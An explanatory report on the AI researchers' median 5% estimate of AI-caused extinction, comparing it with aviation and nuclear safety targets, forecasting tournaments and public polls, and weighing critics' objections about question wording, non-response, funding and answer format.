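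The comparison is still in use. On 30 November 2026, *Would You Board a Plane With a 10% Chance of Crashing?* by the blogger BrooklynDad_Defiant! (2026) applied it to Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20%.

For the comparison to match the survey, the engineers would also have to disagree widely about the odds. A sensible passenger would still refuse to board, but might wonder how much the engineers knew about the plane.

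AI Impacts compared the risk to Russian roulette in its January 2024 press release. A revolver with one bullet in six chambers has a 16.7% chance of firing, which is close to the 16.2% mean answer to the general extinction question. The revolver would need twenty chambers to match the 5% median. The AI Daily Brief reproduced a post from X saying that the "average AI researcher" saw "literal Russian Roulette odds", although at least half of the respondents to that question had put the risk at 5% or less.

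Roulette is a fair comparison for the group's pooled opinion but a poor one for the typical member's.

In its September 2026 report on Evan Hubinger's estimate of over 10%, Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety warning that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing still doesn't know how to make it safe. This is a better comparison than the essay's because it concerns aircraft that don't exist yet, but it illustrates one person's estimate rather than the survey's.

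Axios added that a 10% estimate inside an AI lab can be "shorthand for enormous uncertainty", but that almost nobody would tolerate such a risk from "a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor". Wiggins (2026), in *Why Doesn’t the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?*, similarly imagined a new kind of nuclear power that gave the whole world cheap energy but had a 10% chance of killing everyone within 50 years, and thought most people would hold off.

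### What regulators tolerate

Official safety targets for planes and reactors are far stricter than 5%. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the general objective is for an aircraft's systems to cause less than one accident in 10 million hours. If about 100 different failures could each cause a fatal accident on a large aircraft, each one may happen no more than once in a billion hours. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency plans to apply the same limit to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas.

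In the United States, aircraft manufacturers can follow the Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which relates the acceptable probability of a failure to the severity of its effects. This guidance is one accepted way to meet the legal requirements, but is not itself legally binding.

At a rate of one accident per 10 million flight hours, a passenger would have to fly nonstop for more than 58 years to run a 5% risk of an accident caused by the aircraft's systems.

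The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set goals in 1986 for the safety of people who live near a nuclear plant, according to its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Reactor Risk*. Their risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents, and their risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of their risk from all other causes.

Suppose a person's chance of dying in other accidents is 1 in 2,000 a year. Under the first objective, a nearby reactor could then add at most 1 in 2 million. The survey's hundred-year variant had a median of 5%, which is also about 1 in 2,000 a year if the risk is the same every year. If all of that 5% were a risk of death, the risk from AI would be about a thousand times the limit for the reactor.

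These targets are less strict than they look, because the NRC describes them as "goals" and not limits. They also apply to one plant at a time. What is Nuclear's *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment* gives a subsidiary goal for large early releases of radioactivity that works out to no more than one per reactor every 100,000 years. A reactor that just met this goal would have a 0.1% chance of such a release in a century, and a hundred such reactors would have nearly a 10% chance of at least one.

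A risk of 10% in a century can be compatible with the NRC's goals if the disaster would strike one region. The AI figure differs because it refers to human extinction, a far larger disaster. The worst event the aviation targets cover is the loss of an aircraft with everyone on it.

### The expected loss

The usual way to take account of size is to multiply the chance of a disaster by the harm it would do. With a world population of about 8 billion, the calculation is

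0.05 × 8,000,000,000 = 400,000,000 deaths

The figure of 400 million deaths is an expected loss, an average over the possible outcomes, and not a prediction that 400 million people will die. This simple calculation assumes a 5% chance that everyone dies and a 95% chance that AI kills nobody.

The calculation also treats the whole 5% as the chance of literal extinction, which the survey question does not establish. If only a fifth of it were, extinction would account for 80 million expected deaths. If the whole estimate is counted as extinction, using the 16.2% mean instead of 5% would give about 1.3 billion.

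Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, uses a fuller formula,

*R* = *H* × *E* × *V*

in which the risk is the probability of a hazard, times the value of what is exposed to it, times how vulnerable that is. Benthall thinks people who talk about AI and extinction are vague about most of these terms. "AI" is too imprecise a name for a hazard, and it is hard to think what would count as "similarly bad" to extinction. The survey does give an answer to the second complaint, permanent and severe disempowerment, but there is no obvious number of deaths to enter for a future in which people live on without any power.

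Benthall also points out that the exposure could, at most, include every human life until the sun burns out. Anyone who counts those lives gets an enormous expected loss from almost any probability, so it hardly matters to them whether the figure is 5% or 0.005%. Some people will take that as a reason to act on very small risks, and others as a reason to distrust multiplying the probability by the loss.

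### Engineers without an aircraft

Mathias Sundin, who wrote the best-known rebuttal of the ten percent claim, objected that estimates of aircraft risk rest on records and designs, while the survey asked about machines that nobody had built. This is a serious problem for the comparison in the *Times* essay. Engineers who warn about a particular plane have drawings, test results and the history of similar planes, and the FAA's guidance has a section on how manufacturers should justify their assumptions and data sources. AI Impacts' respondents only had to enter a number. People would listen to the engineers because of what they know, but the comparison gives the survey's guesses the same authority.

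Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, made a similar complaint about Hubinger's 10%, arguing that the number "sounds scientific" and lends authority to a claim with no data behind it. (Shendruk also gives the deadline as 2030, when Hubinger's forecast was for the next decade.)

The comparisons also leave out the benefits. A passenger who refuses to board loses only a trip. But *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* shows that the same researchers gave an extremely good outcome a mean probability of 23%, and an extremely bad one 9%. Someone who takes those answers seriously might prefer to compare humanity to a very ill patient considering an operation with a 5% chance of death, which many patients would accept.

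A defender of the plane comparison can answer both objections. No regulator would let a new aircraft carry passengers until engineers had data on it, so a lack of data is a reason to keep it on the ground. Harari and colleagues made a similar argument when they pointed out that drug companies must test new medicines before selling them. The patient chooses for themselves and has an illness that may kill them anyway, whereas an AI catastrophe would also kill people who had never agreed to take the risk.

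The defender can add that caution need not mean giving up the benefits. Harari and colleagues accepted that AI might help to defeat cancer, and wanted development to go at "whatever speed enables us to get this right". This reply works only if a delay would make AI safer, and even then some of the people whom AI could have cured would die during the delay.

On that point the researchers were divided. Grace and colleagues asked what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower rate than the current one, 27% the current rate and 38% a faster one. In terms of the plane, slightly more of the engineers wanted to take off sooner than wanted to wait. (They answered in 2023, and newer surveys suggest more support for caution.)

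The comparisons show that 5% is a high probability for an event that would kill everyone, and that calling it "only" 5% makes little sense. But they can't establish that stopping AI development is the right response, because refusing to board a plane takes almost no sacrifice and avoids the danger completely.

### Beside other groups' estimates

A reader's impression of 5% also depends on whose estimates appear next to it.

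The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, ran a tournament on existential risk from June to October 2022 with 169 forecasters. Some were experts on particular dangers, and others were "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about events no more than a couple of years away. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could win money for accuracy and for persuading others. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, so the institute scored the long-range forecasts by how well people predicted each other's answers.

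The table shows the tournament's medians for AI, which Hadshar reported with the institute, alongside the 5% from AI Impacts' hundred-year variant. The last row comes from 59 people who attended a 2026 summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk.

| Group | Number | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 88 | AI reduces humanity to under 5,000 people by 2100 | 0.38% |
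| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | 29 | the same | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 655 | AI causes extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment within 100 years | 5% |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | 59 | extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% |

The researchers look alarmed compared with the superforecasters, whose median is a thirteenth of theirs, and calm compared with the safety leaders, whose median of 25% is five times theirs. The safety leaders' figure is no guide to what AI researchers in general believe, because people who think the danger is small rarely make a career of preventing it.

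Different definitions explain some of the gaps. The tournament's question left out disempowerment, so its figures should be lower than AI Impacts', and the safety leaders' figure covers pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI. The tournament forecasts also included the possibility that very advanced AI never arrives. In a follow-up survey, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070. The median forecast for human extinction by 2100 was then 1% among superforecasters and 6% among the 23 experts who answered. The experts' figure is about the same as the 5% from AI Impacts' outcome question, which makes a similar assumption.

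The superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for extinction from AI is small next to 5% but large next to their estimates for other dangers. They put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.074% from nuclear war and 0.0043% from causes unrelated to human activity, such as asteroids. Their median estimate for extinction from all causes was 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

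The institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, and the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to prevent such catastrophes. Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share. But when asked to divide $50 billion, assuming nothing was already being spent on these problems, the superforecasters put nuclear risk first by the end of the tournament. Superforecasters, who estimated the risk from AI at 0.38%, and experts, who estimated it at 3%, therefore had nearly the same priorities among catastrophes, though the questions didn't ask them to weigh AI safety against other kinds of spending, such as hospitals.

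It would help to know which group forecasts better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked the tournament's first 38 questions with known answers. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts.

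The superforecasters' error about a mathematics contest is a reason to be wary of their low extinction figure, but a weaker one than it seems. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the institute found almost no correlation between how accurate people were and how much existential risk they saw.

Argument didn't settle the matter either. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side changed the other's views much in four months of discussion, despite the prizes for persuasion. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. In its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. An estimate of 5% would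 therefore encourage the concerned group, but it is more than 40 times the sceptical group's figure.

A newer panel shows how much such estimates depend on the pace of progress. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts in May and June 2026 how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe by 2100 in which more than 10% of people died within five years. Their median estimate was 2% if progress up to 2030 was slow and left AI as a capable assistant. It was 10% if progress was rapid and AI could match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. A disaster on that scale could still leave billions alive, so neither figure is an estimate of extinction risk.

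### How people weigh a small chance of extinction

Research suggests that many people regard a 5% chance of extinction as serious, but not as the top priority. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* reports five studies with 2,147 participants in the United States and China. The median American put the chance of human extinction this century at 5%. But participants thought the chance would have to be around 30% before preventing extinction became society's highest priority.

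They thought the problem deserved far more resources than it gets, but saw it as one of several important issues. On this evidence, a newspaper reader who learns that AI researchers put the risk of extinction at 5% could believe the number, agree that governments should do more, and still care more about another issue.

The American estimate covered extinction from any cause, while the researchers' 5% covered AI alone. Readers who already assumed a 5% overall risk may not be startled by the researchers' figure, although it would mean that AI alone poses as much risk as they had expected from all causes combined.

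A smaller study, *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, had a similar result. Its 395 American participants gave medians of 1%, 5% and 20% for the chance of extinction within 50, 100 and 500 years. A constant risk of 5% per century would come to 2.5% in 50 years and 23% in 500. The answers are close enough to those figures to suggest that people were thinking about time and not just typing a small number, though people give far lower figures when a survey asks in a different format. These participants, too, tended to want the government to make preventing extinction a higher priority.

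People who would refuse to board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing still rank a 5% chance of extinction below other problems, which may seem odd. This is partly because a passenger can stay at home, while a government has many problems and can't avoid any of them. Wiggins offers another reason, the affect heuristic, the habit of judging a risk by the feelings it provokes. People react strongly to vivid, emotive dangers, and most of them don't find extinction by AI vivid or emotive.

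If Wiggins is right, better arguments alone won't make the figure more frightening. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* fits this explanation, since appeals to reason did little to change how much importance participants placed on preventing extinction. People can picture a plane crashing, which may be why campaigners have kept using the image since 2023.

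## Objections to the surveys and the replies

Comparing the five percent figure with the risk of a plane crash makes sense only if the figure reflects what AI researchers believe and their beliefs are evidence about the danger. Critics have questioned both assumptions, several of them in a Scientific American article after the January 2024 headlines. Grace answered a few of their points in the same article and many more in the FAQ of October 2025.

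### The wording of the questions

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of the roughly 20,000 researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023, but he declined to answer after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that he liked some of them, but that many came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He particularly disliked the instruction to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist, which not every researcher takes for granted. In his view, people could use almost any answers to such questions to support an alarming conclusion.

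Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that it asked about extinction without explaining how or when this would happen, or what the AI would be capable of. He called this "baseless speculation" and said that such vague ideas are a smokescreen that draws attention away from more urgent problems.

Grace replies to the charge that the survey was one-sided by pointing out that half of the respondents saw the questions about everyday risks first. They rated eleven worrying scenarios, and Grace and colleagues report that 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 71% thought the same of worsening inequality. The list also included a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals, which is not an everyday risk. Grace and colleagues also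 asked a question that reflected a sceptical view, namely how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research. Of those who saw the question, 55% answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent".

This shows that the survey covered more than doom, but not that its extinction questions are neutral. Naming extinction may lead people to give it a higher probability than they otherwise would. Critics could check this using the anonymised data AI Impacts has published, by comparing respondents who had already rated everyday risks with those who hadn't. If thinking about deepfakes and inequality makes extinction seem remote, the first group should have given lower answers.

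The survey's different versions of the question test some of the narrower complaints. Dietterich's objection to assuming HLMI applies to the outcome question but not to the general variant, whose median was also 5%. Van Erven wanted to know how and when extinction would happen. The control variant gives a cause, though a vague one, and people who saw it gave higher answers. The hundred-year variant gives a deadline, and its median was also 5%. Neither addition lowered the median, though a detailed scenario might still produce quite different numbers.

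Van Erven's point about a smokescreen is harder to test. It concerns how people use the 5% figure, so it could be right even if the figure is accurate. Grace told Scientific American that the various concerns "all add together" as a reason to be careful.

### Who answered and who didn't

Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected that AI Impacts had left out the leading conferences on AI and ethics, FAccT and AIES, and had relied on people replying to an email from strangers. (She is not the Melanie Mitchell who checked the ten percent claim.) She ignored her own invitation, as she generally does with requests for extra work. She suspected that other busy people had done the same, leaving a sample of junior researchers and "people who are keen to have their voices heard".

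She was right that well-known researchers replied less often. Grace and colleagues looked up public information about random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents and found several groups that were under-represented.

| Group | How much they took part | How they answered |
|---|---|---|
| Industry researchers | 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | median of 5% for catastrophe, the same as academics |
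| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | less extreme expectations, good or bad |
| Authors with over 1,000 citations | 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted | 59% gave an extremely bad outcome at least 5%, against 57.8% of all respondents |
| People in Asia | 84% as likely to respond as the average person contacted | median of 10% on the extinction question among those with a first degree from Asia, against 5% for Europe and North America |

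Correcting for these gaps would hardly change the result. Well-cited authors answered much like everyone else, and even among those with over 10,000 citations, 56.3% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. The exception was respondents with twenty or more years in the field, whose median was a little below 5%. Including more people from Asia would raise the estimate.

Adding the ethics conferences would probably make little difference to the median either, because they are much smaller than the six venues AI Impacts used. If AI Impacts had added 1,000 authors to the 20,000, and those authors had responded at the usual rate and all answered below 5%, the share of respondents giving at least 5% would have fallen from 57.8% to about 55%. Mitchell's point matters more for the label "AI researchers", which seems to include people who study AI's effects on society.

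The more serious worry is that people who fear AI were keener to take part, or that people who find such fears silly stayed away. This is hard to check because opinions, unlike citation counts and addresses, are not easy to look up. Critics who put the response rate of the 2022 survey at 4% miscounted, but even a rate of 15% leaves plenty of room for this kind of bias. Still, 15% is not bad for a survey of this kind. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 online surveys in which the median response rate was 26%. Based on that analysis, a survey sent to more than 20,000 people would be predicted to get a rate of about 10%.

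Grace's first reply is that the invitation was vague and didn't mention risk. It did include the organisers' names and affiliations and links to earlier surveys, so a curious recipient could have found out more. In 2022 Grace sent invitations with different logos, including those of AI Impacts, the University of Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI. All drew similar response rates, although she says this was not a careful experiment.

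She also points out that about 95% of respondents who answered any question in 2023 reached the end. In the AI Impacts FAQ, she calculates that the median extinction estimate would still have been 5% if the 5% who dropped out had been the least worried people in the sample and another 5%, also the least worried, had skipped the extinction question.

That calculation leaves out 492 people who opened the survey but answered nothing. Dietterich may have been one of them. They could see at most three pages of questions, and only the third mentioned extinction, so Grace thinks few can have left because of it. But if all 492, and the 74 participants who never answered the outcome question, would have answered it with less than 5%, then only 47.8% of the 3,270 people who opened the survey would have given 5% or more, and the median would have been just below 5%. This is an extreme assumption, since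 people also close surveys for reasons unrelated to their views, but the median is less secure than the 95% suggests.

The FAQ has a more direct test of whether worried people were overrepresented. AI Impacts asked everyone how much they had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% chose "a great deal", which the survey described as having a particular interest in the subject. Nearly all AI safety researchers would choose that answer, so they can't have made up much more than a tenth of the sample. Grace then looked only at people who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little", meaning it had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as the whole sample's. Those who had thought about it "a lot" or "a great deal" had a median of 9%.

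This is good evidence that campaigners and safety specialists didn't produce the five percent figure by flooding the survey. It can't show that sceptics were fairly represented, because excluding the most interested respondents doesn't add anyone who never replied. Researchers who think speculation about the future of AI is a waste of time had a reason to ignore the invitation, whether or not it mentioned risk. They would be missing from every subgroup, including the one that had barely thought about the subject.

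How different would the non-respondents have to be? On the outcome question, 57.8% of respondents gave at least 5%, and respondents were 15% of the people with working addresses. The median for everyone invited would be below 5% if the share of non-respondents giving at least 5% were less than

(0.5 − 0.15 × 0.578) ÷ 0.85 = 0.486

or 48.6%. A gap of about nine percentage points between those who replied and those who didn't would therefore be enough. Gaps of that size are not unusual in surveys, and nothing in Grace's evidence excludes one.

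A boycott by sceptics would have to be fairly large to have this effect by itself. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who didn't want to take part a link to explain why. Only twelve people used it, and two of them objected to the expected consequences of such research, including attention to long-term risks at the expense of other problems. Based on this tiny poll, Grace says opinion could account for something like 10% of refusals, though she doubts the share is that high. If 10% of non-respondents were sceptics who would all have answered below 5%, and the rest resembled the respondents, about 53% of everyone invited would still have given 5% or more. The boycott would need to include about 16% of non-respondents to bring the median below 5%.

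Grace suggests that a better check would be to pay some people much more than $50 and see whether the answers change as more reluctant researchers take part. Until someone does that, it is safer to attribute the 5% to the researchers who responded than to the whole field. Even if non-response has distorted the figure, a true median of 3% or 4% would not require anyone to change their view of AI researchers very much.

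### Effective altruism and the survey's funders

Some critics are suspicious of the survey's funders. Grace and colleagues name two, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. According to Scientific American, Open Philanthropy promotes effective altruism, and AI Impacts has also received money from Effective Altruism Funds. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with money and time, and many of its supporters regard AI as one of the greatest threats to humanity. Nirit Weiss-Blatt told the magazine that more people were reconsidering "letting effective altruism set the agenda" for the AI industry and its regulation.

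Grace replied that this criticism was hard to answer. "I guess I could probably denounce EA or something," she said. She pointed out that she had written what she considered one of the best articles on the arguments against AI driving humanity extinct, and that opinions at AI Impacts varied more than people thought.

Grace replies in the FAQ that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so the team has little reason to please any particular funder. She adds that much of the money raised for the survey goes to the respondents, to persuade a wider range of people to take part. She thinks it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then feel obliged to bias the results for the funders.

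This reply reasonably answers the suspicion that somebody slanted the results on purpose, but it doesn't address the subtler influence of who funds and publicizes the surveys, which requires no dishonesty. People who think extinction is the most important question about AI are more likely to pay for surveys that ask about it, and to put the answer in the headline of a press release. Without them, journalists might have no five percent figure to quote, and the median answer to some other question might be well known instead.

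But choosing a question doesn't determine how people answer it. Respondents could enter zero, and in 2022 a quarter of those who saw the outcome question did. The team also registered its plan for the 2023 survey in advance and put the questions and data online, so critics can check for a slant without guessing at motives. The funding helps to explain why the figure is so prominent, but nobody has shown that it made the figure higher.

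### What respondents had in mind

Grace's largest concession is that it is "not entirely clear" what sort of extremely bad outcomes the experts imagined, which she lists in the FAQ among the survey's main weaknesses. Some respondents commented on disasters other than extinction, including disempowerment. If many respondents were thinking of such outcomes, she writes, summing up the results as a risk of extinction can be misleading.

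She adds that the two ideas may bring different causes to mind. Someone who reads that AI could cause extinction may picture an engineered virus. A respondent who answered 5% may instead have imagined governments and companies gradually handing their decisions to machines until no one could take them back, without anyone being killed. A government would do quite different things to prevent the virus than to prevent the handover.

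Grace and colleagues note that answers about "extremely bad" outcomes were close to those about extinction and disempowerment, which might suggest that respondents mostly had those two outcomes in mind when they read "extremely bad".

This explanation fits the medians but fits the means less well. An "extremely bad" outcome is a broader category than extinction or disempowerment, and the outcome question assumes that HLMI will exist, so it should draw higher answers. Yet in 2023 its mean was 9%, compared with 16.2% for the general variant. The general variant also covers disasters caused by less capable systems, but those seem unlikely to explain so large a gap.

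The difference between the answers may come from the format of the questions. The outcome question makes people divide 100% among five outcomes, two of them good, whereas the extinction question asks for a single number and lists no alternatives. Some respondents may also not consider disempowerment extremely bad. A researcher who expects machines to run the world fairly well could give a high answer to the extinction question and a low one to the outcome question.

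Neither question supports the 5% as an estimate of literal extinction. The figure is better evidence about a loosely defined group of disasters that would end human control of the future, though even then the average depends a good deal on how the question is asked.

### Can anyone put a number on extinction?

A critic could accept everything so far and still think the survey worthless, because researchers can report their guesses honestly without knowing anything about the future. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest version of this argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They accept forecasting as an academic exercise but object to governments relying on it, because a government that restricts people's freedom, for example by limiting the open release of AI models, owes them a reason they could reasonably accept.

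Some critics consider three ways to justify a probability. The most common is to count how often similar things have happened. A car insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk from the accident records of similar drivers, called a reference class. Human extinction through AI has no good reference class. Forecasters have tried the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it.

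Researchers can also derive a probability from a theory. Nobody has seen an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises, so they can extend that relationship to much larger asteroids and estimate the chance of a global catastrophe. There is no such theory for AI, because the outcome depends on inventions and political decisions. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions far weaker than those about asteroids. The comparison with the brain also has no bearing on whether people would lose control of AI.

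That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". People sometimes trust a forecaster's judgement without an explanation if the forecaster has often been right before. But skill at predicting elections may not carry over to extinction, and forecasts of very rare events are hard to score. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1%, even for events with a one-in-a-million chance. To be 95% sure that the better forecaster would get the better score, a judge would need about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

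The example is a weaker objection to an answer of 5%. If someone regularly said 5% about one-in-a-million events, a judge would notice the error much sooner, because about five in every hundred should happen if the estimates were right, and almost none would. But nobody has tested the survey's respondents on such events.

Narayanan and Kapoor name the AI Impacts survey and repeat the complaint about non-response bias, but their main objection is that combining many people's guesses doesn't help if the people share the same biases. They think AI researchers probably overestimate the risk, since many entered the field because they believed AI could change the world, and a technology that powerful could also do terrible harm.

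This kind of selection might also work the other way. People convinced AI will end in disaster have a strong reason not to build it, and those who do build it have a reason to believe their work is safe. We can't tell from the survey which effect is larger. The mean probability respondents gave to an extremely good outcome was more than twice the mean for an extremely bad one, as one would expect if they chose the field because they had high hopes for it.

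Shendruk made the argument more bluntly in her September 2026 complaint about Hubinger's 10% estimate. She called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and said that combining experts' predictions only turns many baseless numbers into one. She also quoted Grace and colleagues' admission in the survey paper that experts in a subject often forecast badly, but she left out their statement soon afterward that the average of many poor predictions can still be fairly accurate.

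Averaging can help, but it depends on where the errors come from. One can think of each answer as

answer = truth + shared error + personal error

If some people guess too high and others too low, their personal errors partly cancel out. Averaging 1,321 answers shrinks the typical personal error by a factor of about 36, the square root of 1,321, but does not reduce any error the respondents share.

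Combining forecasts helped in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. On the questions that now have known answers, the participants' median forecasts were more accurate than the typical participant's by about one standard deviation, roughly the difference between a middling forecaster and one in the top sixth. Those questions concerned the near future, and forecasters had past trends to go on. There are no such trends for extinction, so the error that respondents share could be almost all of the error, and surveying more people would not reduce it. Shendruk goes too far in suggesting that combining guesses is always useless, but she may well be right about this case.

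### One chance in fifteen million

The most awkward evidence for anyone who quotes the 5% comes from an experiment on the public, which Karger and colleagues described in their 2023 report on the tournament. They asked college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100. When people answered as a percentage, the median was 5%. Others first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million. The first median is 750,000 times the second.

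The experiment changed both the examples and the form of the answer, so it isn't clear which had the effect. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the report, one reader suspected that asking for percentages had affected the answers, because people usually see percentages used for ordinary events, such as a party winning an election, and odds used for very unlikely ones, such as winning the lottery. Another thought that a series of tiny probabilities would itself lower the answers. Either way, the experiment doesn't show that 1 in 15 million is the more sincere answer.

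*Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post about what should follow the tournament, describes a more general tendency to treat a very small chance as zero until someone asks about it, and then as much larger than it is. If that happened with the AI Impacts survey, asking about extinction may have helped create the estimate.

One of the institute's employees, writing in a personal capacity, said that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but that it was probably weaker among the tournament's experts because most of them already had considered views. A critic replied that even a much weaker effect would matter. If the other format lowered AI researchers' answers by a factor of only a thousand, 5% would become 1 in 20,000. The critic asked for a test on experts.

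Grace doubts that the effect undermines her survey, partly because, to her knowledge, researchers have observed it only once. She says that someone who believed the chance was one in a million, and felt obliged to type a whole number, would type 0 or 1, not 5. Many people also gave much higher answers, and she finds it hard to believe that everyone who typed 20% or 50% meant a tiny chance. Finally, she argues that if seeing other examples of rare events led people to lower their estimates, those who had thought longest about AI should have given the lowest answers, but they gave the highest.

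Her point about whole numbers explains less than it seems to, because the college graduates could also have typed 0 or 1 and their median was still 5%. They may not have had a definite belief to round, in which case their answers could have come largely from the question. People who have thought about AI for years may also differ from others in ways unrelated to practice with small probabilities, since those who find the danger plausible have more reason to keep thinking about it.

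Her own survey provides some evidence of how much a question's format affects researchers' answers. AI Impacts asked half of them for the year by which HLMI would have a given chance of being feasible, and the other half for the chance that it would be feasible by a given year. The 50% chance was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second's. Both questions were meant to produce the same forecast, so a factor of two is a large difference, though far smaller than a factor of 750,000. But the question was about dates, and most people gave middling probabilities, so the result doesn't show how researchers would handle a very small chance.

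Grace's replies are also in tension with each other. To show that worried people hadn't skewed the sample, she pointed out that respondents who had barely thought about the subject also had a median of 5%. Someone who doubts that the number carries any information could cite the same fact. If those respondents give the same answer as AI researchers in general, and college graduates give it when asked about extinction from any cause, then 5% may just be what people type when they mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

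### What a rough guess can still show

Grace's main claim is that the numbers refute the belief that nobody working in AI is worried about extinction, which holds even if the numbers are inaccurate. Non-response doesn't weaken the claim either. On the outcome question, about 1,560 published researchers gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and that count would be the same if everyone who ignored the invitation had put the chance at zero.

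The format experiment is a stronger objection, because a researcher who would have answered "1 in 15 million" on another form is not worried in any ordinary sense. But some of the evidence of concern doesn't involve probabilities. The survey gave some respondents a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that a very advanced AI would carry out its instructions to the letter even where that wasn't what people meant. More than half of them called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, although they generally didn't think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. Grace and colleagues also cite a 2022 survey of 327 researchers who study how computers process language, 36% of whom agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

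These results don't depend on anyone's ability to tell 5% from 0.005%. They are much better evidence that many researchers take the possibility seriously than they are for any particular number.

Shendruk and other critics usually make the argument that the numbers are baseless against people who find the 5% frightening, but it applies equally to people who find it comforting. If the figure is a hunch, a writer can't use it to show that the danger is either large or small. The same is true of the superforecasters' 0.38%, which also rests on judgement without a reference class or a theory.

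Narayanan and Kapoor begin their essay by asking whether readers would believe them if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years. Nobody would, partly because the claim lacks evidence and partly because people already have good reason to think a landing very unlikely. They can therefore reject the 80% figure and still have a rough estimate of the risk. Someone who rejects the survey's 5% has no such estimate, and would need separate arguments about AI before concluding that the risk is high or low.

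## What the public believes and whether the surveys changed it

In October 2025, 53% of American adults said in a poll that AI was likely to destroy humanity. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 people, between the 23rd and 27th of that month, how likely each of five predictions about AI was to come true "at some point in the future". A fifth of respondents said it was very likely that "AI will destroy humanity", and about a third said it was somewhat likely.

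The 53% is a share of people and the researchers' 5% is a probability, so comparing them doesn't show that the public is ten times as worried as the researchers.

### What "somewhat likely" means

We can't compare the two directly because the pollsters didn't ask what probability people mean by "somewhat likely". If it means a chance of 10% or more, 47% of the researchers who answered the general extinction question in 2023 would have called the catastrophe at least somewhat likely, which is close to the public's 53%. If it means a chance above 20%, no more than about a quarter of the researchers would have. A researcher who gave the median answer of 5% would probably have chosen "not very likely", which would put them with the other 47% of the public.

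The questions also describe different events. The extinction question includes permanent disempowerment, which some people might not count as destroying humanity. When *Beliefs about the end of humanity* asked Americans for the percentage chance of extinction this century from any cause, the median answer was 5%. The public can therefore seem very worried when answering in words but no more worried than AI researchers when giving a percentage.

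The answers to the other four predictions are another reason not to read "likely" as "more likely than not".

| Prediction | Very likely | Very or somewhat likely |
|---|---|---|
| AI keeps improving but never surpasses human intelligence | 22% | 61% |
| AI can perform any intellectual task a human can | 22% | 64% |
| AI helps to solve problems such as curing cancer and stopping climate change | 15% | 60% |
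| AI becomes so intellectually advanced that humans can't control it | 25% | 63% |
| AI destroys humanity | 20% | 53% |

A majority of respondents called each prediction likely, even though some of the predictions are hard to reconcile. 61% expected AI never to surpass human intelligence, and 63% expected it to become too advanced to control. These add up to 124%, so at least about a quarter of respondents called both likely. They may have used "likely" to mean something like a one-in-three chance, or they may have judged each prediction without considering their other answers.

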